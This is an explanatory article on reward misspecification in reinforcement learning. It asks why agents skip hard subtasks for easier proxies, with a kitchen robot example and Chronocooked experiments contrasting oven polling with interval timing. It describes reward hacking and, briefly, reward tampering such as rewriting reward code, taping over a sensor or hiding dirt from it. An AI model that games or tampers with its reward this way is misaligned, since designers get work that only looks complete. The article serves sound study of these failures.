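# Why misspecified rewards lead agents to skip hard subtasks for easier proxies

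## What it means for an agent to prefer an easier subtask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its designers write a rule that assigns reward to events, rather than instructions for doing the task, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. If the rule gives about as much reward when the difficult part of the task is left out, training can produce an agent that does something easier and never learns the difficult part, but still looks successful when the designers measure its reward.

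The standard description of such an agent has few parts. At each step the agent is in a state (the situation at that moment, such as a robot's position and what it is holding) and takes an action, after which a new state and a reward follow. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later reward usually counting for less:

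G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. Because most environments are partly random, the agent is trained to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes.

A hard subtask is a difficult part of the intended task, and a proxy subtask is an easier activity that earns some or all of the reward meant for the hard one. Saying that an agent "prefers" the proxy describes which policy training selected, and does not imply reluctance, boredom or a wish to save effort. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes goals to trained networks using a definition based only on behaviour, which requires no "desire" inside the model.

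### True reward and proxy reward

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which ranks behaviour as the designer would, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. According to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, designers settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than what they care about. They may also forget part of the task. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot drives into lava because its proxy reward leaves out an aspect of the task that turns out to matter.

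*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's preferences. For skipped subtasks, it is more useful to call a reward misspecified only when it ranks policies differently from the designer, including when it scores two policies equally but the designer prefers one. A proxy that doubles every true reward, for example, does no harm because the ranking stays the same.

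The proxy reward, a signal, is easy to confuse with the proxy subtask, an activity. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes but trained the agent on the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a highway, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed was the proxy reward, waiting on the ramp was the proxy subtask, and merging was the hard subtask that the larger networks skipped.

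*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes rewards as both defining the task and laying the "bread crumbs" that let an agent learn it efficiently. Good rewards are hard to write partly because a reward can do one of these well and the other badly. If a cleaning robot earns a single point when the whole house is clean, the point defines the task quite accurately but offers almost no guidance. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent that receives no reward cannot update its policy, so it keeps acting at random until it finds a reward by chance.

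Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which means adding reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Giving a robot a point for every plate it lifts off the table provides plenty of guidance, but the robot can also collect a high reward by lifting and replacing the same plate repeatedly.

### Three ways for a subtask to be hard

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In one version, each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. A robot gets 2 whether it cleans all three rooms or skips the kitchen, so the reward alone doesn't favour either policy. If the kitchen is also hard, the robot is more likely to skip it, but "hard" can mean several things. The figures that follow extend the example and are illustrative.

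A subtask may be difficult to learn. Suppose the designer notices the gap and adds 0.1 for a spotless kitchen. To earn it, the robot must clear the counters, wipe them and put everything back. A robot that still moves mostly at random completes that sequence perhaps once in 10,000 episodes. The attic is a bare floor, and the robot earns the reward for it within the first dozen episodes. It soon earns 2 out of a possible 2.1, about 95 per cent of the maximum, and the remaining 0.1 requires a long series of actions with no reward along the way. Longer training might still teach the robot to clean the kitchen.

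Penalties are a different obstacle, and they can stop even a robot that already cleans kitchens well. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward per minute for battery wear, and the kitchen takes 40 minutes to clean. The robot would lose 0.4 to earn 0.1, so the best policy under the proxy reward leaves the kitchen dirty. More training makes the robot skip the kitchen more reliably. The owner values a clean kitchen at 1 and would gladly accept the 0.4 penalty.

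Sometimes the environment makes the harder subtask difficult to start. Leaving the battery charge aside, suppose the family occupies the kitchen for most of the day, so the robot must wait at the door for an average of 100 minutes before it can start. The proxy reward gives 0.01 for each minute spent sweeping the hallway, whether or not the hallway is dirty. By waiting, the robot forgoes 1.0 in hallway reward to gain 0.1 from the kitchen. Even if the designer raised the kitchen's reward to its proper value of 1, the two policies would only tie, which suggests that the hallway reward needs fixing. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) identify two conditions that make learning very sensitive to errors in the reward. One is that the agent cannot often visit some high-reward states, as with the kitchen here. The other is that the agent can return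 as often as it likes to an intermediate state that is useful as a step towards the goal but worth little in itself.

### The argument and what would refute it

The case for expecting an agent to skip the hard part rests on three premises:

1. Payoff: the proxy reward gives a policy that omits the hard subtask as much return as one that includes it, or nearly as much.
2. Ease: the proxy subtask is easier than the hard subtask to learn, to carry out, or to find an opportunity for.
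3. Selection: training moves towards whatever raises the return soonest or most.

If all three hold, the trained agent will tend to omit the hard subtask.

The payoff premise is the easiest to check. One can compare the returns, under the proxy reward, of the best available policy that includes the hard subtask and the best that omits it. If the policy that includes it has a clearly higher return, the premise is false. An agent may still skip the subtask, but then the reward has defined the task adequately and failed to guide the agent to it. How large the difference must be depends on the learner, since a margin of 5 per cent, as in the kitchen example, can easily be lost in the noise of training.

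Two formal accounts of a good reward treat exact ties differently. For Abel and colleagues, a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies only if every one of them earns strictly more than every unacceptable policy, so a tie counts as failure. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards "hackable" only if there are two policies that the proxy reward ranks strictly one way and the true reward strictly the other. They present the reward that omits the kitchen as an example of an unhackable proxy, since no change that raises the robot's proxy return can make the house dirtier overall. But a robot that never enters the kitchen still satisfies this guarantee, so Abel and colleagues' stricter criterion is better for judging rewards when the concern is skipped subtasks.

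The ease premise becomes circular if the only evidence that a subtask is hard is that the agent skipped it, so difficulty has to be measured independently. An experimenter could train fresh agents on each subtask separately and count the episodes they need, record the time or energy a competent agent spends on each, and log how often the environment offers the chance to do each one. If the supposedly hard subtask came out no worse on any of these measures, the premise would fail and the omission would need another explanation, possibly luck.

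The selection premise is the weakest of the three. The reward an agent finds soonest can differ from the largest reward available. The robot that stops at 2 has found the soonest reward, while one that trained long enough to reach 2.1 would have found the largest. Skalse and colleagues assume only that optimisation tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward, and they point out that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not the best available. Shah and colleagues note that when two solutions score equally well in training, the outcome depends on chance (such as the network's random starting values) and on the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.

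Repeated training runs would count against the premise if they regularly produced the hard behaviour even though omitting it earned as much reward and was easier. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It reports that agents with enough memory showed some sensitivity to elapsed time in an oven task where constant checking would have worked just as well. The argument therefore supports a prediction about what training usually does, which a single agent that learns the hard part does not overturn.

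### Failures that look similar

A robot that can't clean the kitchen would also leave it dirty. Shah and colleagues offer a provisional test of capability: a model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. This test would identify a robot that can clean kitchens but skips them because of the battery charge, since it would clean the kitchen after brief retraining with a higher reward for doing so.

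Brief retraining is a less decisive test for a robot that never learned to clean kitchens because its reward never made the skill worth learning. That robot lacks the skill and may not acquire it so quickly. A better test is to train a new robot from the start, with the same body, network and training budget, on a reward that gives kitchen cleaning proper weight and provides some guidance along the way. If the new robot succeeds, the old reward was at fault. If it also fails, the cause may be inability, such as an arm too short to reach the counter, which no change to the reward would fix.

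Reward tampering is different from skipping a hard subtask. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and they explicitly exclude gaming a reward function that works as written. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward, as when a cleaning robot rewrites it so that every room counts as clean, or with the information that reaches the program, as when the robot tapes over its dirt sensor. A robot that skips a kitchen it gets no reward for cleaning does neither, and it receives the reward the designer's rule specifies. The boundary is not always this clear. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they observe that a reward function could in principle penalise it like any other behaviour,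 provided that its effects show up in the state. A robot that sweeps crumbs under the rug, where the sensor cannot detect them, could reasonably be described as either tampering with its reward or gaming it.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursue something other than what they were rewarded for. For example, when experimenters moved a coin from its usual place at the end of a level, a game-playing agent ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway. Ngo and colleagues recount a case that looks even more like a proxy subtask. An agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key was a sensible way to open boxes. When the experimenters made keys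 more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Key-collecting resembles hallway-sweeping, but the agent in that experiment was never rewarded for collecting keys. Watching an agent under its original training conditions distinguishes the two failures. The key-collecting agent does the whole intended task there, including opening boxes, and goes wrong only when the conditions change. An agent with a misspecified reward skips the hard part even during training, while earning a high return. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen in the same system. A robot whose reward ignores kitchens may also go wrong in an unfamiliar house for unrelated reasons, and adding kitchens to its reward would fix only the first fault.

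## Checking the oven instead of estimating elapsed time

A robot that has put soup in an oven can judge how long the soup has been cooking, or it can stand at the oven and keep trying the door. Psychologists call the first skill interval timing, which means judging how much time has passed, over seconds to minutes, without a clock. The second is polling, a computing term for repeatedly checking whether something has happened. Polling requires no sense of time, so an agent rewarded only for the soup has no reason to learn interval timing, which is harder.

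Pednekar and colleagues built Chronocooked, a simulated grid-based kitchen, to study interval timing in trained agents. They adapted its tasks from psychology experiments so that the only information the agent lacks is elapsed time. In one task an agent can do perfectly well by repeatedly checking the oven, while in others the reward depends on timing. Comparing the tasks helps distinguish an agent that skips timing because the reward doesn't require it from one that can't keep time.

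### The fixed-interval task

Animal researchers have long used fixed-interval schedules, in which food becomes available only after a set delay and pressing a lever before then has no effect. In the kitchen version, the agent starts a hidden timer by putting an onion in the oven. It can take out the soup only after a fixed number of steps, called the target duration. If it tries earlier, nothing happens and it can try again on the next step. The only reward is +1 for delivering the soup.

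With a target of 12 steps, a polling agent tries the oven at every step and gets the soup at step 12, the earliest possible moment. An agent with a perfect internal clock also gets it at step 12. Discounting makes later soup worth slightly less, so no policy can beat polling, and an agent that comes back late does slightly worse. The polling rule, "if the oven is on, try it", is also very simple, works for any duration, and requires no memory of earlier steps.

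Both agents deliver the same soup at the same time, so they earn the same return. To distinguish them, Pednekar and colleagues recorded the first oven check, which is the number of steps between the oven starting and the agent first trying it. An agent that polls from the start scores 0, and one that estimates the duration well scores close to the target. The measure doesn't capture polling after the first check. An agent may wait until step 10 and then check at every step until the soup is ready, which would be a sensible way to use an imprecise clock, but its score of 10 would reflect only the wait.

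The researchers trained three kinds of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) chooses each action from the current view of the kitchen and keeps no record of earlier views. The other two kinds are recurrent, so they carry information from one step to the next. They are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design, and the continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), which is inspired by biology. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units. Each agent trained for 900,000 steps on a single target duration of 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 24 steps, and the researchers ran every combination four times.

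These were the average first checks, in steps, for the CNN and the larger recurrent networks:

| Target duration | CNN | LSTM, 125 units | LSTM, 256 units | CTRNN, 125 units | CTRNN, 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 8.8 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 17.1 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
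| 24 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 16.9 |

The CNN checked almost at once, whatever the duration. The larger LSTMs waited for nearly the whole interval, and in eight of their twelve results the difference between the average first check and the target was not statistically significant. The larger CTRNNs also generally waited longer for slower ovens, but they always checked early, by an average of 1.4 to 7.1 steps.

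Networks with only 8 memory units behaved erratically. The small CTRNN polled from the start when the target was 4 or 6 steps. The small LSTM waited 12.5 steps on average for a 12-step soup, but only 10.9 steps for a 24-step one.

### Why the larger networks waited

The CNN had little choice but to poll the oven, so it is not a clear example of an agent settling for an easier proxy. While the soup is cooking, an agent that stands still sees the same picture at every step. A network without memory responds the same way at step 3 as at step 11, so it cannot wait at one and start checking at the other. It can delay only by moving around, which changes what it sees. The CNN may have polled because the reward didn't favour timing or because it couldn't keep time, and results from the fixed-interval task cannot distinguish between these explanations.

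The larger LSTMs are more informative because they evidently could delay their checks but had no need to. If a tie in reward forced agents into the easier behaviour, these networks would have polled as the CNN did, but they waited instead. Waiting even carried a small risk of collecting the soup late. At a target of 18 steps, the first checks of the LSTM with 125 units averaged 18.2 steps with a standard deviation of 2.4, so some must have come after the soup was ready, when a polling agent would already have collected it.

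Pednekar and colleagues find it noteworthy that this behaviour emerged without an explicit incentive, but they don't establish why. One plausible explanation is the way training assigns credit. Trying the oven at step 12 leads to soup, so training makes the agent more likely to try it in similar-looking situations. A CNN can't distinguish step 3 from step 12, so it becomes more likely to check at both. A recurrent network can tell the steps apart, so training can encourage a check near step 12 without encouraging earlier checks, which bring neither gain nor loss.

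If this is right, the argument's claim about ease is weak, as well as its claim about selection. Repeatedly checking the oven seems easier to a person writing down the rule, but a network with memory may learn to check at the right time just as easily. Whether the proxy subtask is easier then depends on the network.

The LSTMs' behaviour may not reflect a sense of time. An agent can also delay its first check by walking through a fixed sequence of movements, and Pednekar and colleagues examined this possibility by counting distinct action sequences. An earlier version of the paper also included a peak-interval test, which in animal research means withholding the usual reward on some trials to see whether responses peak around the time it normally arrives and then tail off. All the networks checked the oven uniformly, with no such peak. The researchers consider the test unfair because the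 agents had never trained in that situation, but the result suggests that the waiting was closely tied to the training conditions.

### When only the right counter pays

In Chronocooked's temporal bisection task, the agent can get the soup by polling the oven, but it can't learn from polling where to take the soup. The oven runs for either a short or a long duration, such as 4 or 18 steps, with equal probability. Short-cooked soup goes to one delivery counter and long-cooked soup to another. The agent earns +1 for delivering to the correct counter and nothing for delivering to the wrong one. It can take as long as it likes, and trying the oven early still does no harm.

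Before discounting, an agent that always uses the same counter earns 0.5 on average because it is right half the time, while an agent that can tell the two durations apart earns 1. Skipping the hard part halves the reward, so the payoff premise is false here and the reward specifies the timing task well.

The researchers used 14 pairs of short and long durations and trained each agent for 960,000 steps. They then tested it on durations from 1 step up to the long duration plus 4 steps, and recorded how often it chose the long counter. A run passed if that proportion rose with duration along an S-shaped curve, or if it was below 20 per cent for durations up to the short one and above 80 per cent from the long one upwards.

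The CNN delivered soup in every run but passed the timing test in only 8.3 per cent. The LSTM with 125 units did both in every run. The CTRNN with 125 units delivered soup in 85.4 per cent of runs and passed the timing test in 75 per cent of those.

The CNN had clearly learned to cook, carry and deliver, and it could have doubled its reward by choosing the right counter. The reward was well specified, so the CNN failed because it was unable to choose correctly. When an agent has never learned a skill, the suitable test is to retrain a fresh agent on a better reward, and this experiment comes close to that. The task and training budget differ slightly from those of the fixed-interval task, but the result makes it unlikely that a better reward would have given the CNN a reliable sense of time there. Someone who saw only the fixed-interval result could easily have blamed the reward for a limit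 of the network.

The 8.3 per cent is small but not zero. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that a network without memory may get information about time from temporal-difference learning, which trains an agent by comparing its successive predictions of future reward. This evidently wasn't enough to make the CNN reliable.

The main difficulty for the smallest recurrent networks was instead learning the whole sequence of cooking and delivery. With 8 memory units, the LSTM delivered soup in just 22.2 per cent of runs and the CTRNN in 16.7 per cent, but every run that delivered soup also passed the timing test. The test leaves out failed deliveries, so its perfect scores alone would give far too favourable a picture of these networks.

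In a harder version of bisection, performance fell sharply even though the reward remained sound. Several ovens start at different times, and the agent must take each soup to the correct counter for an equal share of the reward. The larger recurrent networks succeeded in 79 per cent of the bisection tasks on average with two ovens, but only about 25 per cent with three. Adding ovens did not make the reward more favourable to guessing, so performance fell because the networks had not learned to handle the harder task within the training budget.

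In an earlier experiment, the same group showed an LSTM agent a video one frame at a time and trained it to mark every fourth frame (Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues, 2025, *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*). Each correct mark scored +1, and each wrong or missed mark scored −1. Over a 20-frame episode, perfect timing scores 5 and doing nothing scores −5. Marking every frame, the equivalent of polling, would score −10, from 5 rewards and 15 penalties.

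That agent learned the task, and the activity inside its network rose and fell with a period matching the target interval. The agent still kept time when the researchers replaced the training video with a blank one. This is better evidence of an internal clock than a late first check, since the researchers looked inside the network and removed the visual cues. But the larger LSTMs in Chronocooked delayed their checks even though there was no penalty for checking early. For networks like these, a penalty may make accurate timing more reliable, but it may not be necessary for some form of timing to appear.

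### How much a failed check would have to cost

Polling wins the fixed-interval task because failed checks are free, and a small charge would change the ranking. The following example uses Pednekar and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, but the other figures are illustrative. Suppose the soup takes 12 steps to cook and a further 2 steps to deliver. An agent that collects it immediately delivers it at step 14, and the return, counted from when the oven starts, is

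0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.869

A polling agent and an agent with a perfect clock both earn 0.869. If the clock runs two steps slow, the agent first checks at step 14, delivers at step 16 and earns 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.851. If it runs two steps fast, the agent first checks at step 10, finds that the soup isn't ready, and checks at every step until it is, which also earns 0.869. So when checks are free, an agent that estimates the time can match a polling agent but can't do better.

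Next, suppose that every failed check costs 0.01. An agent that polls from step 0 makes 12 failed checks, at a cost of 0.12, or about 0.114 with discounting:

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹¹) ≈ 0.114

The agent loses about the same amount whether its clock runs two steps slow or two steps fast. With the slow clock, it makes no failed checks but loses about 0.017 by delivering late. With the fast clock, it makes two failed checks and loses about 0.018.

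| Policy | Return with free checks | Return at 0.01 per failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Polling from the start | 0.869 | 0.755 |
| Perfect clock | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Clock two steps fast, then polling | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| Clock two steps slow | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Checking every fifth step | 0.843 | 0.824 |

An error of two steps is realistic for these networks, since the LSTM with 125 units had a standard deviation of 2.1 steps in its first checks at a target of 12 steps. Even a clock that always runs two steps slow beats polling once the charge for a failed check exceeds about 0.0015. At a charge of 0.01, polling does better only if the agent returns about 14 steps late, which is longer than the soup takes to cook.

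In the last row of the table, an agent that checks every fifth step makes two failed checks and then collects the soup three steps late, for a total loss of about 0.044. It does much better than constant polling, although it has learned nothing about how long this particular soup takes. It only needs to space out its checks, which it could do by walking a short distance from the oven and back. With the charge, constant polling no longer scores the same as timing the soup, but an agent with a good clock still does only slightly better than one with a rough routine.

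There is evidence that agents respond to such penalties. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, found that agents shifted from penalized measurements to their own estimates of the situation. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) reports that a pole-balancing agent learned to measure only when necessary once measuring was penalized.

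### Paying less for badly timed soup

Chronocooked's multi-timer task bases the reward on when the agent checks the oven. The oven can have any of several target durations, each with its own visible state, and the agent must learn how long to wait for each. Pednekar and colleagues used two sets of durations: 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, and 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 steps. They began with one duration and added the next when the agent's performance passed a threshold, with a limit of 1.75 million training steps.

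The agents first went through an easier stage. They could not remove the soup before the target time, and soup they collected late earned 0.1 instead of 1. In the later stages, a check outside the permitted window earned nothing, even if the agent then delivered the soup.

On its own, the reduced reward of 0.1 for late checks makes polling more attractive, though it might look like an incentive to learn timing. A polling agent is never late. In the 12-step example, it would still earn 0.869, while the return of the agent whose clock runs two steps slow would fall from 0.851 to about 0.085. The researchers observe that the best policy in this stage is to check at or before the target time, so an agent with an uncertain clock would do well to check very early. Polling loses its advantage only in the later stages, when checking too early also forfeits the reward.

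The researchers first taught the agents to deliver soup under a rule that polling satisfies, because very few runs of any network learned the task when the strict timing requirement applied from the start. The 12-step example suggests why. If only a check at exactly step 12 counts, an agent whose clock is two steps off earns nothing, just like an agent that polls or one that has never found the oven. An agent that improved its clock from six steps off to two would see no change in its reward.

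Agents could have learned to poll in the opening stage and never stopped. The results depend heavily on the network and the width of the window. In the lenient version of the task, a check counted if it came after the next-shortest duration and no later than the target. For the shortest duration, any check up to the target counted, so polling from the start worked while there was only one duration to learn. The CNN never got beyond that stage. All the recurrent networks reached the stage with five durations, where 83 per cent of CTRNN runs and 42 per cent of LSTM runs met the performance threshold within the training limit.

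In this version, learning a single duration took the CTRNNs, on average, only about 2 per cent as many training steps as the opening stage, and the LSTMs about 5 per cent. They had little to unlearn, since the main change was that late soup earned 0 instead of 0.1. The second duration was the first real test, because an immediate check would now be too early for one of the two ovens. The recurrent networks passed it, which shows that an agent can still learn to time after being rewarded early in training for something polling can achieve.

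In the exact version, where the check had to come precisely at the target, even the recurrent networks struggled. No CTRNN run got past a single duration, although 63 per cent of LSTM runs did. The CNN never left the opening stage. The CTRNNs had done better than the LSTMs in the lenient version, so their failure here can't simply mean that they were unable to keep time. They could place a check within a range but not on an exact step. A designer who saw only the exact version might conclude that the CTRNNs had avoided timing, when they had learned a coarser form of it that this version didn't reward.

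### When polling is the right answer

A reader may object that polling is a good way to get soup and should not be treated as a defect. It is reliable, works for any duration and collects the soup at the first opportunity. An engineer who wanted only soup would have no reason to build a more complicated agent that was sometimes late.

For that engineer, the objection is correct. The reward ranks policies just as the engineer would, so it isn't misspecified. When the CNN polls, it isn't skipping a hard subtask, because timing was never part of the intended task. An earlier version of Pednekar and colleagues' paper similarly concedes that constant checking is not incorrect for the goal of delivering soup, although it shows a lack of time-keeping.

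A designer may also care what happens while the soup cooks, because opening a real oven lets out heat and a robot standing at the door is not doing anything else. If the designer wants soup first and as little checking as possible second, the fixed-interval reward is misspecified, because polling gets the same reward as a single well-timed check. The obvious fix is to add the second preference to the objective.

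In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) train agents to do well on the task first and, among policies that do equally well, to prefer the one that observes and decides least often. Their agents can commit to waiting for several steps without looking, and they note that the task reward alone does not encourage this. In a cooking task with an 18-step soup, their agent finished in 33 steps and twice committed to a 5-step wait. It used part of the cooking time to fetch a dish. Any policy that included an unbroken 15-step wait would have needed at least 37 steps.

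In their coffee-making task, a handwritten routine took 54 steps because the agent stood idle while the coffee brewed. Once the agent had learned to commit to a 15-step wait, the researchers filled that time with a trip to fetch the sugar, which reduced the total to 45 steps. But an agent trained in the ordinary way, with a reward that counted only the time taken to finish, also reached 45. If the other jobs are part of the task and delay is penalized, the agent already has a reason to leave the machine and may not need a separate penalty for checking.

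But checking the oven less often is not the same as having a sense of time. Watson and colleagues showed their agents a countdown of the remaining cooking steps, and they say that an agent would not learn to wait appropriately if soup that had just started cooking looked the same as soup that was nearly done. In many kitchens a countdown would be the sensible solution, since a designer who can fit a timer to the oven has little need for an agent that estimates the duration itself.

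Some designers do want the agent to estimate elapsed time. Pednekar and colleagues are interested in robots that work alongside people, and a robot with a more human-like sense of time might better anticipate what a person is about to do. A robot that polled would only learn that the person had already acted. The fixed-interval reward is inadequate for this purpose. Some networks happened to learn timing under it, but a designer would be relying on luck and the choice of network. The difference between polling and timing would also become obvious in a kitchen where opening the oven early ruined the soup. An agent that had learned to poll would spoil every batch there, even though it had earned the highest possible return in training.

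## Movement used as a clock

If opening the oven early ruined the soup, an agent could no longer succeed by repeatedly trying the oven, but it still wouldn't have to estimate elapsed time. Suppose the soup takes 12 steps to cook, and the agent always walks the same 12-step route around the kitchen before it tries the oven. It opens the oven on time without the internal estimate the designer intended.

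Pednekar and colleagues call this embodied timing, in which an agent uses a fixed sequence of its own actions to measure elapsed time. They contrast it with implicit timing, in which the agent keeps track of time internally and doesn't depend on particular movements. An agent that times implicitly may still walk around while it waits, but it could take a different route each time and still be back when the soup is ready.

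A reward for good timing depends on when the agent responds. If T is the step at which it tries the oven, the designer can pay any amount f(T), for example 1 if T is 12 and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward is then

E[f(T)] = Σₜ P(T = t) f(t)

where P(T = t) is the probability that the agent tries the oven at step t. Nothing the agent did before step T appears in the formula. Two agents with the same distribution of response times therefore earn the same reward, whichever f the designer chooses. A charge for failed checks discourages polling, but an agent that times its wait by walking makes no failed checks. A charge for movement would also penalize an agent that kept time internally while it fetched a dish.

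A very strict timing rule may even favour the walk. In a simulated grid every action lasts exactly one step, so a 12-step route always takes 12 steps, whereas an internal estimate of elapsed time can be slightly off.

### A network without memory that reproduced intervals

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that an agent whose network had no memory used its own movements to keep time. The agent views a screen and can act only by shifting its gaze in small steps. While it looks at a central cross, a red cue flashes, and a yellow cue follows after a delay of 10 to 100 frames (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds). To earn a reward, the agent must then move its gaze to a target after an interval close enough to that delay. It can't repeatedly check whether enough time has passed by looking at the target, because reaching the target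 ends the trial. It also can't rely on a single memorized duration, because the delay varies.

The researchers compared an LSTM with a feedforward network, which, like the CNN in Chronocooked, responds only to the current view. The LSTM matched the intervals almost perfectly, including intervals that were not in its training data. The feedforward network also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately.

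The two networks kept time differently. The LSTM agent held its gaze near the centre during the first interval. Activity inside its network worked like a counter, rising steadily until the yellow cue and then falling back to its starting level over about the same length of time.

The feedforward agent began moving its gaze along a regular path as soon as the red cue flashed. At the yellow cue, it left that path and followed another one to the target. When the time between the cues was longer, its gaze travelled further along the first path and then took correspondingly longer to reach the target. Each position on the screen gave the network a different view, so it could choose the next movement from what it saw. The position of its gaze stored the elapsed time, which the network itself could not store. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy" because the agent passes information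 to itself through its surroundings. In animal behaviour research, "stigmergy" refers to individuals passing information to one another in this way.

The feedforward agent's intervals varied more from trial to trial. It tended to make the longest intervals too short and the shortest too long, and it did worse on intervals that were new to it. Its errors also grew with the length of the interval, as they do in people and monkeys, and an established model of human timing roughly fitted its results. The agent without an internal clock therefore made the more human-like errors, so a similar pattern of errors is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

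Whether embodied timing was the easier option depended on the network. When the researchers divided 100-step stretches of training experience into 10-step pieces, the feedforward agent did much worse but the LSTM agent did not. The LSTM agent also learned just as well when they fixed the LSTM's internal connections at random values throughout training. The activity of an untrained recurrent network already changes over time, so the rest of the agent may only have to learn to read it.

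### Rats that let a treadmill keep time

The feedforward agent had to use its gaze because it had no memory, but animals with good memories also rely on movement. In *The Embodied Nature of Well-Timed Behavior* (2019), a study that later appeared in *PNAS* (2020), Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues trained rats on a 90 cm treadmill with a sugar-water dispenser at the front. A rat got a reward if it waited at least 7 seconds after the belt started before entering the area near the dispenser. The reward was largest at 7 seconds and shrank with further delay. A rat that entered too early had to run for an extra 1 to 10 seconds, and the earlier it entered, the longer it had to run.

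That penalty made repeated early attempts a poor strategy, but it didn't require the rats to estimate 7 seconds. Most of them developed a routine of starting at the front, staying almost still while the belt carried them to the back wall, and then running forward without pausing. The belt moved at 10 cm per second, so the ride took up to 7 or 8 seconds, depending on where the rat started. After about 15 daily sessions, the rats reliably arrived just after the 7 seconds were up. Of the 54 rats, 14 never adopted the routine, and they tended to enter earlier, at more variable times and with fewer correct trials. Even practised rats timed their approach poorly when they didn't follow the routine.

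The researchers then made the routine less useful. For a new group of 10 rats, they chose the belt speed at random on each trial, from 5 to 30 cm per second, so the ride to the back could take from roughly 2.5 to 15 seconds. For another group of 8, they removed the 1.5-second grace period that had let rats start in the reward area without penalty. Neither group became as accurate as the rats in the original task. Rats that had already mastered the original task also became less accurate when the researchers made either change for a single session.

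A sudden change might disrupt any trained animal, so the new groups provide stronger evidence. They had 30 sessions to learn another way of timing the wait and never caught up. Still, a belt that keeps changing speed may make the task harder in other ways, perhaps by distracting the rat. Safaie and colleagues also acknowledge that rats without the obvious routine may have used subtler movements that the tracking missed. The results show that the routine greatly improved accuracy, but they don't rule out an internal sense of time.

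### Counting action sequences

Researchers can see the routine in a rat's movements or a gaze path by plotting them. Pednekar and colleagues instead measured it numerically, by starting each Chronocooked agent from several positions in the kitchen and counting the distinct action sequences it used while the soup cooked. A count close to 1 suggests that the agent relies on a fixed routine. The larger LSTMs and CTRNNs had high counts, which suggests implicit timing.

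The count can mislead in both directions. An agent that takes a different fixed route from each starting position gets a high count even if it times the soup entirely by walking. An agent that stands still for 12 steps and then tries the oven gets a count of 1, although it needs an internal clock to know when to stop waiting. Polling also produces a low count because it repeats one action.

Polling probably explains a contradiction in the researchers' account of the CNN. In their results section, they describe it as lacking time-keeping in the fixed-interval task, but in their discussion they credit it with embodied timing in the same task. The data support the first description. The CNN tried the oven almost at once, however long the soup took, whereas an agent that timed the soup by walking would have walked longer when the soup took longer.

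The CNN may also have used movement to keep time in other tasks. In temporal bisection, the agent must take short-cooked and long-cooked soup to different counters. As the cooking time increased, the CNN switched abruptly from one counter to the other. A fixed route could produce this switch, because the agent's position when the soup was ready would depend on the cooking time. The researchers also credit one CNN run with timing a single duration exactly, but their appendix shows no CNN run getting past the opening stage of that task. If that run did succeed, movement is the most likely explanation, because a network without memory cannot stand still for a chosen number of steps.

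The kitchen may have been too small for the CNN to use movement as a clock reliably. A gaze can pass through many positions on a screen, but the Chronocooked kitchen has at most 15 squares, and counters occupy some of them. On a long walk, the agent soon returns to a square it has already visited, and without memory it can't tell the second visit from the first.

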